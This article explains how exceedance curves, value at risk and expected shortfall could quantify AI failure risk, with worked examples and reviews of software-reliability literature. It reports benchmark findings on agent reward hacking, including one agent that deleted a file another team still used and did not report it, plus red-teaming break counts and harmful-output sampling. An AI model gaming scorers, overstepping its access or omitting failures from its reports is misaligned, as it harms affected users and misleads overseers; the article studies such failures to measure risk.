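# Exceedance Curves and Tail Risk Measures for AI Failures

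## Exceedance curves, expected shortfall and the failures they would describe

An exceedance curve shows how often losses exceed a given size. Insurers draw these curves for hurricanes and earthquakes, and safety engineers draw them for reactors and chemical plants. In both fields a few events cause most of the damage, and an average over all events describes them poorly. Tail risk measures, such as the widely known value at risk and expected shortfall, summarize the far end of the curve in one number. The same tools could in principle describe the failures of AI systems, such as leaked records, destructive actions by software agents, or instructions given to people who intend harm.

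Most AI evaluations report a simpler measure, the failure rate, which is the share of trials in which something went wrong. A recent example is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security startup opened at the start of December 2026. One of its benchmarks measures reward hacking, which means getting a good score through a loophole instead of doing the task. The published figure is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. It ranges from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one run, an agent assigned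 to free space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

That deletion adds one to the count, and so would an agent fudging a throwaway exercise. This is a sensible way to compare the habits of different models, though the samples are small (Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% around Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1%). But a company deciding whether to give an agent access to its production systems cannot calculate an expected cost from 0.8%, let alone a worst case. It would also need to know how bad each failure is and how much it will use the agent.

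The failure rate depends on how much use it is measured over. Gray Swan also runs red-teaming competitions, in which people deliberately try to make models fail. For one set of these, it reports 157,308 successful breaks in 5.7 million messages, a rate of 2.8% per message, but 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26%, managed at least one break. The breaks were also concentrated in a minority of participants. The average participant sent more than 1,200 messages, so if every message had carried an independent 2.8% chance of success, almost everyone would have managed a break. Instead, only 26% did, and they averaged about 133 breaks each.

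Some AI failures have been graded by severity. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* is an online collection of 3,607 reports from users whose agents misbehaved. Of these reports, 3.4% describe irreversible or critical harm, 20.5% describe at least a real cost to recover, and 58.6% describe at least some recoverable loss. These cumulative shares already have the shape of an exceedance curve, but they don't show how often failures occur, because nobody knows how many agent sessions the reports were drawn from. The reports are also unverified, and a language model labelled them.

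*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, finds that incidents per unit of use appear to be falling while the largest losses per incident appear to be rising. Its examples range from an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy to the wrongful-death lawsuits of 2026. A few prominent cases are weak evidence of a trend, and lawsuits are not settled losses. But if the pattern is real, a failure rate would show only the fall in frequency and miss the rise in severity.

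### Where the tools come from

Insurers have used catastrophe models since the late 1980s. Each model starts from an event set, a long list of simulated storms or earthquakes, each with a yearly rate. It calculates the loss from each event using the insurer's exposure, meaning the buildings at risk and their value. Sorting the losses by size gives the exceedance curve. This lets an insurer with forty years of claims estimate the loss from a storm expected once in two hundred years, but the estimate depends entirely on the quality of the event set.

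Nuclear engineers developed much the same curve for reactor safety. In 1967 the British reactor-safety specialist F. R. Farmer proposed judging designs against a line on a graph of release frequency against release size, so that larger releases had to be rarer. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 plotted the frequency of accidents that would kill more than a given number of people, and industrial regulators later adopted similar graphs. Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick provided the general form. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recounts that in 1981 they described risk as a set of triplets, each consisting of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. Sorting the triplets by consequence and adding up the likelihoods from the worst downwards gives an exceedance curve.

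For an AI system, the event set would be a list of ways it can fail, and the exposure would be how much it is used. The loss calculation is harder to adapt. A storm model contains engineering data on how a given wind affects a given roof, but there is little comparable data on how a given wrong answer affects the person who receives it.

### Severity, exposure and the curve

Severity is the size of the harm from one failure, measured in money, injuries or points on a stated scale. Exposure is the amount of use over which failures are counted, such as queries, miles or policy-years. Srivastava (2026) proposes *R-BED*, a method for evaluating deployed AI systems that requires a stated unit of exposure for every rate, whether a request, session, transaction or decision. He also warns against averaging severity grades. "Severe" is worse than "minor", but we can't say how many times worse, so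 graded harms should be reported as the probability of reaching a given grade or higher. The user reports above therefore support an exceedance curve but not an average loss.

To illustrate the other measures, suppose that an AI service can fail in three ways. The failures are independent and follow a Poisson process, so each type occurs at a constant average rate and one failure does not make the next more likely.

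| Failure type | Loss each time | Average number a year | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | $1,000 | 100 | $100,000 |
| Moderate | $100,000 | 1 | $100,000 |
| Severe | $50 million | 0.01 (once in 100 years) | $500,000 |
| All | | 101.01 | $700,000 |

Out of every 10,000 failures, about 9,900 are mild, 99 are moderate and one is severe. The severe failure accounts for 71% of the expected loss. A defence that stopped only the mild failures could therefore greatly lower the failure rate while barely reducing the risk.

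Expected loss at least reflects the severe failure, and some AI risk frameworks use no other measure. *CENTRY* (2026), a model for monitoring AI risk, defines that risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period. By this definition the risk in the example is $700,000, but almost no year has a loss of that size. The loss averages $200,000 in about 99 years out of 100 and exceeds $50 million in the remaining year. A firm that set aside $700,000 every year would usually have more than it needed, but would fall far short in the year of the severe failure.

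The exceedance curve distinguishes these cases. For each severity, it gives the probability that losses exceed it in a stated period or amount of use. Catastrophe modellers call the curve for the largest single loss in a year the occurrence curve, and the curve for the year's total the aggregate curve. If failures are Poisson and r(x) is the combined yearly rate of all failures costing more than x, the chance of at least one such failure in a year is 1 − e^(−r(x)). Only severe failures cost more than $1 million, so for that threshold r is 0.01 and the chance is 0.995%. The aggregate curve is harder to calculate because several smaller losses can together exceed x.

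| Amount | Chance that the largest single loss is higher | Chance that the year's total is higher | Return period for the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 64% | almost 100% | 1 year |
| $250,000 | 1.0% | 27% | 3.7 years |
| $450,000 | 1.0% | 2.9% | 35 years |
| $1 million | 1.0% | 1.0% | 100 years |
| $60 million | 0% | 0.005% | 20,000 years |

The occurrence and aggregate curves are far apart at $250,000, because two moderate failures in one year are enough to push the total above that amount, but one is not. The curves meet at $1 million, since in practice only a severe failure causes a loss that large. They separate again at $60 million, because exceeding that amount takes two severe failures in the same year. An insurer whose policy has a limit for each event needs the occurrence curve, while a company asking whether it can survive the year needs the aggregate curve.

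The last column gives the return period, which is one divided by the yearly exceedance probability. The term misleads people because a 100-year loss can happen in any year. The chance of a severe failure within the first ten years is a little under 10%. For a young technology, it is perhaps more important that about nine in ten services with this risk would have no severe failure on record after ten years.

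### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that the year's total exceeds with a stated small probability, which is 1% at the 99% level. In the example, the 99% VaR is about $0.8 million, even though the service can lose $50 million.

The 1% line falls at $0.8 million, immediately below an enormous gap in losses, because a severe failure occurs in only 0.995% of years. The remaining 0.005% are the worst years without a severe failure, which have about seven moderate failures, costing $700,000 in total, plus the usual $100,000 or so of mild ones.

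Expected shortfall, or ES (also known as conditional value at risk, or CVaR), is the average loss over the worst stated fraction of outcomes. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, sets out the standard formula in a paper on AI in business workflows. For a level α, such as 0.99, it reads

ES_α = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR_u du, with u running from α to 1.

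The 99% ES is the average of the VaR at every level from 99% up to 100%. In the example, 995 out of every 1,000 years in the worst 1% contain a severe failure and cost a little over $50 million on average. The other five cost around $0.8 million, so the 99% ES is about $50 million.

For this service, the 99% ES is about sixty times the 99% VaR. The 99% VaR is the loss at which the worst 1% of years begins, so the size of losses beyond that point doesn't affect it. If the severe failure cost $5 billion instead of $50 million, the VaR would still be $0.8 million, while the ES would rise to about $5 billion. VaR is also unstable near a gap between loss sizes like this one. If the severe failure came once in 99 years instead of once in 100, its yearly probability would pass 1%, and the VaR would jump from $0.8 million to about $50 million, while the ES would change by less than 1%. The VaR also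 jumps with the choice of level, from $0.5 million at 98% to $50.2 million at 99.5%. A company could therefore produce a reassuring figure by choosing which measure and level to report, without saying anything false.

However, ES requires much more information. Nearly all of the $50 million comes from two inputs, the rate and the cost of a failure that the service has most likely never had. If those inputs are guesses, the ES is also a guess, and for some heavy-tailed losses the average does not exist. Srivastava recommends reporting VaR or ES only where there is a defensible distribution of losses. Otherwise, he would have the evaluator describe a severe but plausible scenario, list its assumptions, and ask whether the organisation could withstand it, without attaching a probability. That seems right for most AI systems today, although evaluators then cannot compare a rare disaster with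 a common nuisance on one scale.

The definition of ES also matters. Srivastava defines it as the average loss in years when the loss is at least as large as the VaR. This agrees with Perrier's integral for smooth distributions, but it can be badly wrong when losses take only a few sizes. For example, the largest single loss in a year has a 99% VaR of $100,000, because the chance of a larger loss is just under 1%. But the largest loss is at least $100,000 in 64% of years, so Srivastava's formula averages over all of those years and gives about $0.9 million, while the integral gives $49.8 million. AI failure data often come in a few fixed sizes, so the integral is the safer choice.

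Banks have long used the gap between average and tail losses to set their capital. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two US Federal Reserve System economists writing in their own names, describe how this works for loans. The expected loss is the probability of default times the share lost in a default times the amount owed. Banks cover it through interest and provisions. Capital covers the unexpected loss, which is the distance from the average up to a high quantile, set at 99.9% in the international rules. The example service has a 99.9% VaR of about $50.3 million, so by this logic it would need about $49.6 million of capital in addition to covering its expected loss of $700,000.

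Nagaraj and Lee adapt the loan formula to AI agents by multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its "blast radius", or how far the harm reaches. They do not think the idea of capital carries over. Money can absorb a loss when the loss is financial and somebody can later make it good, but no reserve can undo an irreversible harm. Their numbers are illustrative, but the objection does not depend on them. An exceedance curve for deaths or injuries is still useful for deciding what to prevent, but it does not show how large a reserve to hold.

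### Three distributions that share the name "tail"

Writers on AI safety use "tail risk" to mean at least three things, and a result about one does not necessarily hold for the others.

One is the output tail: the rare responses that a model gives to a single fixed prompt. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that yields a refusal a thousand times may yield something harmful on the next try. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability of this for each prompt. They point out that a chance of one in a million matters at a million queries a day. At that volume the model produces one harmful output a day on average. The probability of at least one on any given day is 63%, not the near-certainty that the average might suggest. (A footnote in the paper treats the two figures as equal,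 which holds only when the average is much smaller than one.)

Another is the prompt tail, which concerns the spread of prompts across users. Some prompts are much more dangerous than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study how high the elicitation probability climbs among the worst prompts. This is the probability that one fixed prompt yields a given unwanted behaviour when one samples the model. For a deployment of n queries, they look for the threshold that only one prompt in n exceeds. With 10,000 queries, that threshold is the 99.99th percentile, which indicates what to expect from the worst prompt. The thresholds for different values of n form a full exceedance curve, and the mathematics comes from the same branch of statistics that hydrologists use for floods, but the horizontal axis shows a probability instead of the height of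 the water.

The loss tail is the distribution of harm in the world, which is what insurers and safety engineers mean by "tail". It measures severity, while the output tail and the prompt tail measure only probability.

The experiments record whether a failure occurred, not how severe it was. Jones and colleagues treat a behaviour as present or absent, such as giving working instructions for chlorine gas. Angell and colleagues use an automated judge to score each response from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, then count scores of 0.75 or higher as harmful. Even the full score would not measure severity as a loss curve does, because it depends on the text of the response and not on what anyone does with it.

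In Srivastava's formula, the expected loss per unit of exposure is the probability of a failure, times the probability that the failure causes harm despite the safeguards, times the average severity of that harm. Studies of outputs and prompts help estimate the first of these. Suppose a service handles a million queries a day with the one-in-a-million failure chance above, so that it fails 365 times a year, and one failure in a thousand causes harm. If the average harm costs $100,000, the expected loss is $36,500 a year. If it costs $50 million, the expected loss is about $18 million a year. An evaluation of the model would return the same result in both cases. It would also miss harm that occurs when a system works as its designers intended, which Srivastava counts separately.

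Multiplying averages gives only another average. A loss curve needs the full distribution of losses from a failure, and *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on analysing the risks of the most advanced AI, requires that distribution to be specified before any calculation. The simplest candidate in the paper is the exponential distribution, in which a single parameter sets how quickly larger losses become rarer. Suppose the severe failure in the worked example still occurs once in 100 years and costs $50 million on average, but its cost follows an exponential distribution instead of being the same each time. The failure rate and the expected loss of $700,000 a year stay the same, but a single loss above $150 million, which was impossible before, now has a return period of about 2,000 years.

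## Theory: what these measures require of the data

Expected shortfall depends on the tail of the loss curve, where a new service has the fewest records and often none. Risk managers have still come to prefer it to VaR, mainly because the expected shortfall of combined risks is never more than the sum of their separate expected shortfalls, which isn't always true of VaR.

### Combining two risks

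Suppose a company runs two copies of the service in the worked example, and their failures are independent. Each copy still has a severe failure in 0.995% of years and a 99% VaR of about $0.8 million. But the chance that at least one copy has a severe failure in a given year is 1.98%, so the worst 1% of years for the pair all include one. The pair's 99% VaR is therefore about $50.4 million, far more than the $1.6 million obtained by adding the two separate figures.

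A risk measure ρ is subadditive if the risk of a combined loss never exceeds the sum of the separate risks, or ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y). ES has this property, but VaR does not. In the example, the 99% ES is about $50 million for each copy and about $51.5 million for the pair, well below the sum of about $100 million, because the two copies very rarely both fail severely in the same year.

*Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* (Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori) gives an example with two bonds that never default together. Each bond repays 70 with probability 3%, 90 with probability 2%, and otherwise 100. Measured from the average payout, the 95% VaR is 8.9 for each bond but 27.8 for the pair, while the ES is 20.9 for each bond and 27.8 for the pair. An investor who minimised VaR would therefore put everything into one bond. *Expected Shortfall and Beyond* (Tasche, 2002) notes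 that a large firm could also lower its total VaR by splitting into two smaller ones.

ES is subadditive because the 99% ES is the highest average loss over any choice of 1% of years. Over the 1% of years that are worst for the pair, the first copy's average loss cannot exceed its own ES, which is its average over its own worst 1%. The same is true of the second copy. The pair's ES is the sum of the two copies' average losses over those years, so it cannot exceed the sum of their ES figures. This holds whether or not the copies are independent.

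Subadditivity is one of four properties that define a "coherent" risk measure. The other three are less controversial: larger losses in every outcome must give a higher figure, doubling every loss must double the figure, and adding a fixed amount to every loss must raise the figure by that amount. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) proves that ES is coherent under the integral definition whenever the average loss is finite. Subadditivity can fail under Srivastava's formula.

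### Estimating and checking expected shortfall

With 1,000 recorded losses, the 99% VaR is roughly the tenth largest, and it stays the same however large the top nine are. The ES is the average of the top ten, and a single loss may account for most of it. Consistent with this, Yamai and Yoshiba (2002) found that ES needs a larger sample than VaR for the same accuracy. Danielsson and Zhou (2015), in *Why risk is so hard to measure*, also favour VaR for this reason, although they find that risk forecasts in general are extremely uncertain when samples are small. The difference in accuracy is largest for heavy tails, where the error in a high quantile is typically much smaller than the error in the ES, according to *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010).

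According to *Data and uncertainty in extreme risks* (2017), N observations are not in general enough to estimate ES for tail probabilities below some constant divided by N, even if the losses are known to follow a simple power law. Moving from the worst 1% to the worst 0.1% therefore takes about ten times as many losses. This is a best case, because in practice analysts do not know the form of the distribution.

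ES is also harder to check afterwards. You can check a VaR forecast by counting how often losses exceed it, which for a correct 99% VaR should be about one period in a hundred. Statisticians call a measure "elicitable" if forecasters can be compared using a score that is best on average for the true value, as squared error is for the mean. VaR is elicitable under mild conditions, but ES is not elicitable, as *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) explains, crediting the proof to the statistician Tilmann Gneiting.

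A small example shows why. Suppose that one service loses exactly $10 million every year, while another has a 0.5% chance each year of losing $20 million and otherwise loses nothing. Both have a 99% ES of $10 million. Now suppose that a fair coin toss decides which service's loss a forecaster must predict, and the forecaster doesn't see the result. If a score made $10 million the best forecast for each service separately, it would also make $10 million the best forecast here, because the expected score is the average of the expected scores for the two services. But the 99% ES of this mixture is $12.5 million, so no score can make the 99% ES the best forecast in all three cases.

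Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, get around this with scores that work for the two measures as a pair, so a regulator can compare one forecaster's VaR and ES with another's. They tested this on simulated returns, with 250 observations in each of 10,000 runs. One forecaster used current information about the market and the other used only the long-run distribution. Traditional tests, which check a single forecaster against the outcomes, tended to accept the less informed forecaster even though a better one was available. The comparative test was designed to catch this. When the bank's own model was the better of the two, the test gave it a clear pass in 87% of runs.

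A bank collects 250 daily returns in about a year, but a company that forecasts its yearly AI losses would need 250 years to collect as many observations. The company would have to use shorter periods or pool many similar deployments, and both require assumptions about stability and independence.

### Extrapolating beyond the largest loss

An analyst with few very large losses can try to extrapolate from the moderately large ones. Extreme value theory offers a reason to think that this could work. For a wide class of distributions, the amount by which losses exceed a high threshold u comes closer and closer to one family of curves as the threshold rises. This is the generalised Pareto distribution, which Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, write in a form equivalent to

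P(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ).

Here β sets the scale and ξ, the shape parameter, sets how heavy the tail is. If ξ is negative, losses have a maximum. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential distribution. If ξ is positive, the tail follows a power law with exponent a = 1/ξ, so that far enough out, doubling the size of the loss divides its exceedance probability by about 2^a. (Jones and colleagues' forecasts of the worst prompts use a related result for the largest value in a sample, which leads to the Gumbel distribution.)

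The formula for ES follows from a convenient property of this family. Losses above any higher threshold, including the VaR, follow the same kind of curve with the same ξ, and their average excess is the new scale, β + ξ(VaR − u), divided by 1 − ξ. Adding the VaR itself gives

ES_α = (VaR_α + β − ξu) / (1 − ξ), for ξ below 1.

As ξ approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the ES grows without limit. When ξ is 1 or more, the average loss is infinite, and so is the ES at every level. The VaR is finite for every value of ξ.

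For a pure Pareto tail, where the exceedance probability is exactly proportional to x^(−a), ES is a/(a − 1) times VaR at every level.

| Exponent a | Shape ξ | ES divided by VaR |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 6 |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 11 |
| 1 or below | 1 or above | infinite |

Near the bottom of the table, a small error in the exponent greatly changes the ES. The most common estimator, the Hill estimator, uses only the k largest losses, and its standard error is about a/√k. If an analyst has 50 tail losses and estimates an exponent of 1.2, the 95% interval runs from about 0.87 to 1.53, so the ES could be anywhere from about three times the VaR to infinite. The analyst would need about 140 tail losses to exclude an exponent of 1. Chen and Wang mention a rule of thumb that only the top 1% to 5% of a sample belongs to the tail, in which case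 the analyst would need 2,800 to 14,000 losses in total.

A more basic problem is that the theorem describes what happens as the threshold rises, and nobody knows in advance how high it needs to be. Extrapolation works if the very large losses continue the pattern of the moderately large ones, but in the worked example they don't. So an analyst could fit a curve to thousands of mild and moderate failures and find no sign of the one that costs $50 million.

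### Infinite averages and bounded losses

Estimated exponents below 1, which imply an infinite average, are common for some kinds of loss. Chen and Wang collect estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for both cyber losses and nuclear accidents. For banks' operational losses, which include fraud and system failures, the estimates range from 0.7 to 1.2 across eight lines of business. Six of the eight are below 1, but only two significantly. These are probably the losses most similar to AI failures for which such estimates exist, but that similarity is only a reason for caution.

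Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, call the sample mean "essentially useless" for inference when the tail exponent is below 1. The average tends to keep rising as data accumulate, because new record values pull it up. With an exponent of 0.65, a sample a hundred times larger typically has an average about twelve times higher.

Real losses are bounded, because there is only so much money in the world, and a bounded loss always has a finite average. Taleb and Cirillo accept this, and their paper offers a way to calculate the average. Their method requires the analyst to supply the upper bound. It transforms the data so that this bound moves to infinity, fits a generalised Pareto curve, and then reverses the transformation.

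To test how much the bound matters, suppose that every loss is at least $1 million, that losses follow a Pareto distribution, and that any loss above a cap counts as equal to the cap. The average loss is then as follows.

| Exponent | Cap of $1 billion | Cap of $10 billion | Cap of $100 billion | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $2.9 million | $3.0 million | $3.0 million | $3 million |
| 1.1 | $6.0 million | $7.0 million | $7.8 million | $11 million |
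| 0.65 | $30 million | $70 million | $159 million | infinite |

At an exponent of 1.5, the reply succeeds and the cap hardly matters. At 0.65, the average is finite but more than doubles with each tenfold increase in the cap. Taleb and Cirillo's smoother transformation lowers the figures in the bottom row by about a tenth, but they depend on the cap just as much. The data help little in choosing the cap. In a sample of 50 losses with an exponent of 0.65, there is an 88% chance that none exceeds $10 billion, and the sample then looks the same whether the cap is $10 billion or $100 billion.

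A weaker form of the objection still holds. The average exists, but for very heavy tails it depends mostly on the assumed worst case. A firm calculating its own ES has a natural bound because, as Taleb and Cirillo observe, it cannot lose more than it is worth. But that bound does not limit the harm to everyone else, which a regulator would want to know.

Very heavy tails also reverse the usual argument for spreading risk. Tasche gives an example of two independent losses with an exponent of 1. Each has a 99% VaR of 98, and together they have a 99% VaR of about 203, which is more than the sum of the two. Unlike in the bond example, the higher VaR reflects a real increase in risk. Chen and Wang report a proof that for independent Pareto losses with an exponent of 1 or below, dividing a fixed exposure among several of them raises the chance of exceeding any given amount. An insurer that pooled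 such risks would be worse off, and ES would not show it, because ES is infinite with or without the pooling.

### What a clean test record can show

Many safety tests end with no failures, which leaves no losses to fit a curve to. Such a result still gives an upper bound on the failure rate. If each of n independent tests fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

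After 1,000 tests with no failures, the bound is 0.3%, which allows 3,000 failures in a million queries. Showing that failures are rarer than one in a million takes three million tests with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one. The rule works for any unit of exposure. To show that the severe failure in the worked example happens less than once in 100 years, a company would need 300 years of operation without one, and it would still have no data on what such a failure costs.

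*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA, 1993) made this argument about aircraft software. It considered a system whose allowed probability of failure during a ten-hour flight is one in a billion, so its mean time to failure is ten billion hours. The first failure would take over a million years to appear, on average, in a test of a single copy, and 114 years in a test of 10,000 copies.

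Butler and Finelli used data on six programs to extrapolate from the way software improves as testers fix it. In one program, removing six bugs had cut the failure probability from 98% per input to less than 0.1%. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target once 23 bugs had been removed, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. They concluded that statistical methods could not establish such reliability, even for designs in which several separately written programs vote on the answer.

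They allowed one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but can be tested very quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 16 days. Language models resemble this exception only a little. A developer can run huge numbers of test prompts in parallel, but deployed models also answer queries in parallel, so for a service with a million queries a day, three million test prompts amount to three days of operation.

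Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a Bayesian argument. If an observer starts with almost no opinion about the failure rate and then sees a system run for t hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). The system therefore has only an even chance of lasting another t hours, so an observer would have to see a billion failure-free hours before giving even odds to a billion more.

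A Bayesian can do better by starting with a favourable opinion, but that opinion needs a basis. Littlewood and Strigini consider the track record of the development method. If the method has produced ten successes out of ten, an observer who began with no view should put the chance of another success at 11/12, which is far too low. More debugging has diminishing returns, because testing tends to find the more frequent faults first. In one command-and-control system, nearly twelve times as much testing raised the mean time to failure less than fourfold. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that there was no way to validate ultra-high reliability in complex software, and that one sensible response was to design systems that do not depend on it. British nuclear guidelines of the time did this by never assuming that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands.

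Later writers have softened this conclusion without overturning it. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, stood by their message twenty years later but denied that they had ever set a fixed numerical limit. What one can show depends on the system and the evidence. They wrote that cheaper computing had made far larger simulated tests possible, which shifted the doubt to the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether each output is correct. This matters a great deal for language models, where the oracle is often another language model. If the oracle misses half of the failures, the bound after a test with no observed failures doubles to 6/n.

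The most constructive of the later Bayesian ideas separates chance in the system's behavior from the assessor's limited knowledge of it. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* applies this to systems with two channels, a complex one that will sometimes fail and one so simple that it may contain no faults. If the complex channel fails on one demand in 10,000 and the simple one has a one in 1,000 chance of containing any fault, then, under the approach's independence assumption, the probability that both fail on a given demand is at most the product of the two, or one in ten million. An assessor would not give a language model a serious chance of being faultless, but might give one to a short program that blocks every payment above a fixed amount. Such a program also caps the severity of a failure.

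### Severities that can be averaged

All of this concerns how often failures occur, but ES also needs severities that an analyst can add and divide. Structural engineers have such a scale because they can measure how far the load on a beam exceeds its strength. *A Severity-Aware Reliability Index for Risk-Informed Structural Design* (Leblouba, Barakat and Awad, 2025) uses this scale to define the expected failure deficit, the average shortfall in strength when a structure fails.

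They simulated two designs a million times each, adjusting both to fail in about 1% of cases. The average shortfall was 1.01 in the first design and 2.08 in the second, which faced rare extreme loads. Dividing each figure by the standard deviation of that design's safety margin, so that engineers can compare different structures, gives 0.73 and 1.42. On either scale the second design fails about twice as deeply, even though both fail about equally often. VaR and ES differ in the same way. With a failure rate of 1%, the 99% VaR of the shortfall is about zero for both designs, while the expected failure deficit is almost the same as the 99% ES.

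Dividing by the standard deviation only works when the standard deviation is finite. In another of their examples, a small share of the loads follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.5. The average shortfall is finite but the standard deviation is not, so the index is undefined. They treat this as a warning sign of extreme severity, which seems reasonable, but it leaves the index with no number for the designs where one is most needed. Depth of failure is also only a stand-in for harm, since a beam overloaded by twice as much does not necessarily injure twice as many people.

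Most AI failures have no equivalent of the shortfall, so evaluators grade them instead, and Srivastava's objection to averages applies again. Suppose that every failure of one system is grade 2 on a four-point scale, while another system has 80% of its failures at grade 1 and 20% at grade 4. The second system has the lower average grade, 1.6 against 2. But if the four grades stand for losses of $1,000, $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million, the second system's average loss is about $201,000, twenty times the first system's $10,000. The ranking of the two systems therefore depends on the size of the loss at each grade, which the scale does not record.

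Multiplying grades has the same defect. Failure mode and effects analysis, a standard method in engineering, multiplies ratings for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. With ten-point ratings, a catastrophic failure that almost never happens (10 × 1) gets the same score as a trivial one that happens fairly often (2 × 5) if they are equally hard to detect. Whether the two are equally bad depends on how much harm a severity rating of 10 represents.

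VaR has an advantage over ES when severity grades only rank failures, as most severity ratings in incident databases do. The grade that only 1% of failures exceed stays the same whatever numbers an evaluator assigns to the grades, as long as the numbers keep the grades in order. ES and yearly totals change with those numbers because they average or add them.

### A stable process and independent events

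The 3/n rule assumes that the failure probability is the same in every test and in use. Butler and Finelli note that if it varies over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each period, which takes even more testing. Littlewood and Strigini were particularly worried about repairs, because a fix may introduce a new fault, possibly worse than the one it removed. The only statistical evidence that it hasn't is another long run without failures. AI developers retrain or replace whole models every few months, so by this standard they ought to restart their count of failure-free tests each time. Evidence from an earlier version is still relevant, but how much weight to give it is a matter of judgement.

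The users change as well. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the same software can have very different failure rates at different sites, and that nobody knew how to convert one rate into another. A clean record with ordinary customers is weak evidence of how a system will perform against people trying to break it. Severity can also change even if the failure rate doesn't. If a company lets an agent make payments that it could previously only draft, the same mistakes cost more, and the old loss records no longer represent the service.

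Data can fail to be independent in several ways. Suppose 1,000 tests with no failures consist of 50 prompts sampled 20 times each. If some prompts always cause a failure and others never do, the repeated samples add no information, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/50, or 6%, instead of 3/1,000, or 0.3%. Chen and Wang warn that dependence between successive losses can also distort the Hill estimate of the tail exponent.

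It also undermines backup systems. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Using several programs improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are hard for every program. Suppose a tenth of inputs are hard, and two programs each fail on a random 10% of hard inputs and never on easy ones. Each program then fails on 1% of inputs, and both fail together on one in 1,000, compared with one in 10,000 if their failures were independent.

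Dependence between losses is most serious when many services rely on the same model. Suppose that the two copies of the service at the start of this section share a model, and that their losses always occur together and are equal. A severe failure now costs $100 million, and the 99% ES of the pair rises from about $51.5 million to about $100 million, the sum of the two separate figures. Tasche points out that this sum is always the upper limit, so a company that doesn't know how its risks are related can still calculate the highest ES they could have together. The 99% VaR instead drops from $50.4 million to $1.6 million, because severe failures again occur in 0.995% of years rather than 1.98%, even though a $100 million loss in a year is now much more likely.

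## Experiments that estimate rare failures from fewer samples

Under the 3/n rule, showing that a failure is rare takes many samples, but most safety tests draw only one or a few answers to each prompt. Angell and colleagues sent the same requests to the same models 10,000 times to find out how much such tests miss.

The experiment used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without any jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's safeguards). The five models were small open models that their developers had trained to refuse such requests. Each model first answered each request once, always choosing its most probable next word. It then gave 10,000 answers to each request, choosing words at random according to its own probabilities. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

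| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of the models also changed with the number of samples per request. Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples, but the order reversed at around 1,000.

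The right-hand column shows the share of requests that produced at least one answer judged harmful in 10,000 tries, not the failure rate per answer. A request with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in that many tries. Similarly, if the automated judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of safe requests would appear in the column. The Olmo-3-7B result suggests that the judge was better than this, because its share was only 17.9%. If false flags were spread evenly over the requests, they would have to be rarer than about one in 50,000 answers to keep the share that low. Some of the rise may also come from the switch to random word choice.

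The experiment used more than 15 million answers but still measured the rarest failures poorly. To estimate a probability of one in 10,000 to within about 10%, an evaluator needs roughly 100 harmful answers, which takes a million samples for a single request.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed by drawing answers from a different distribution, called the proposal distribution, in which failures are common. It then corrects for the difference between the two distributions. Angell and colleagues draw answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers much more often, but the estimate still applies to the original model.

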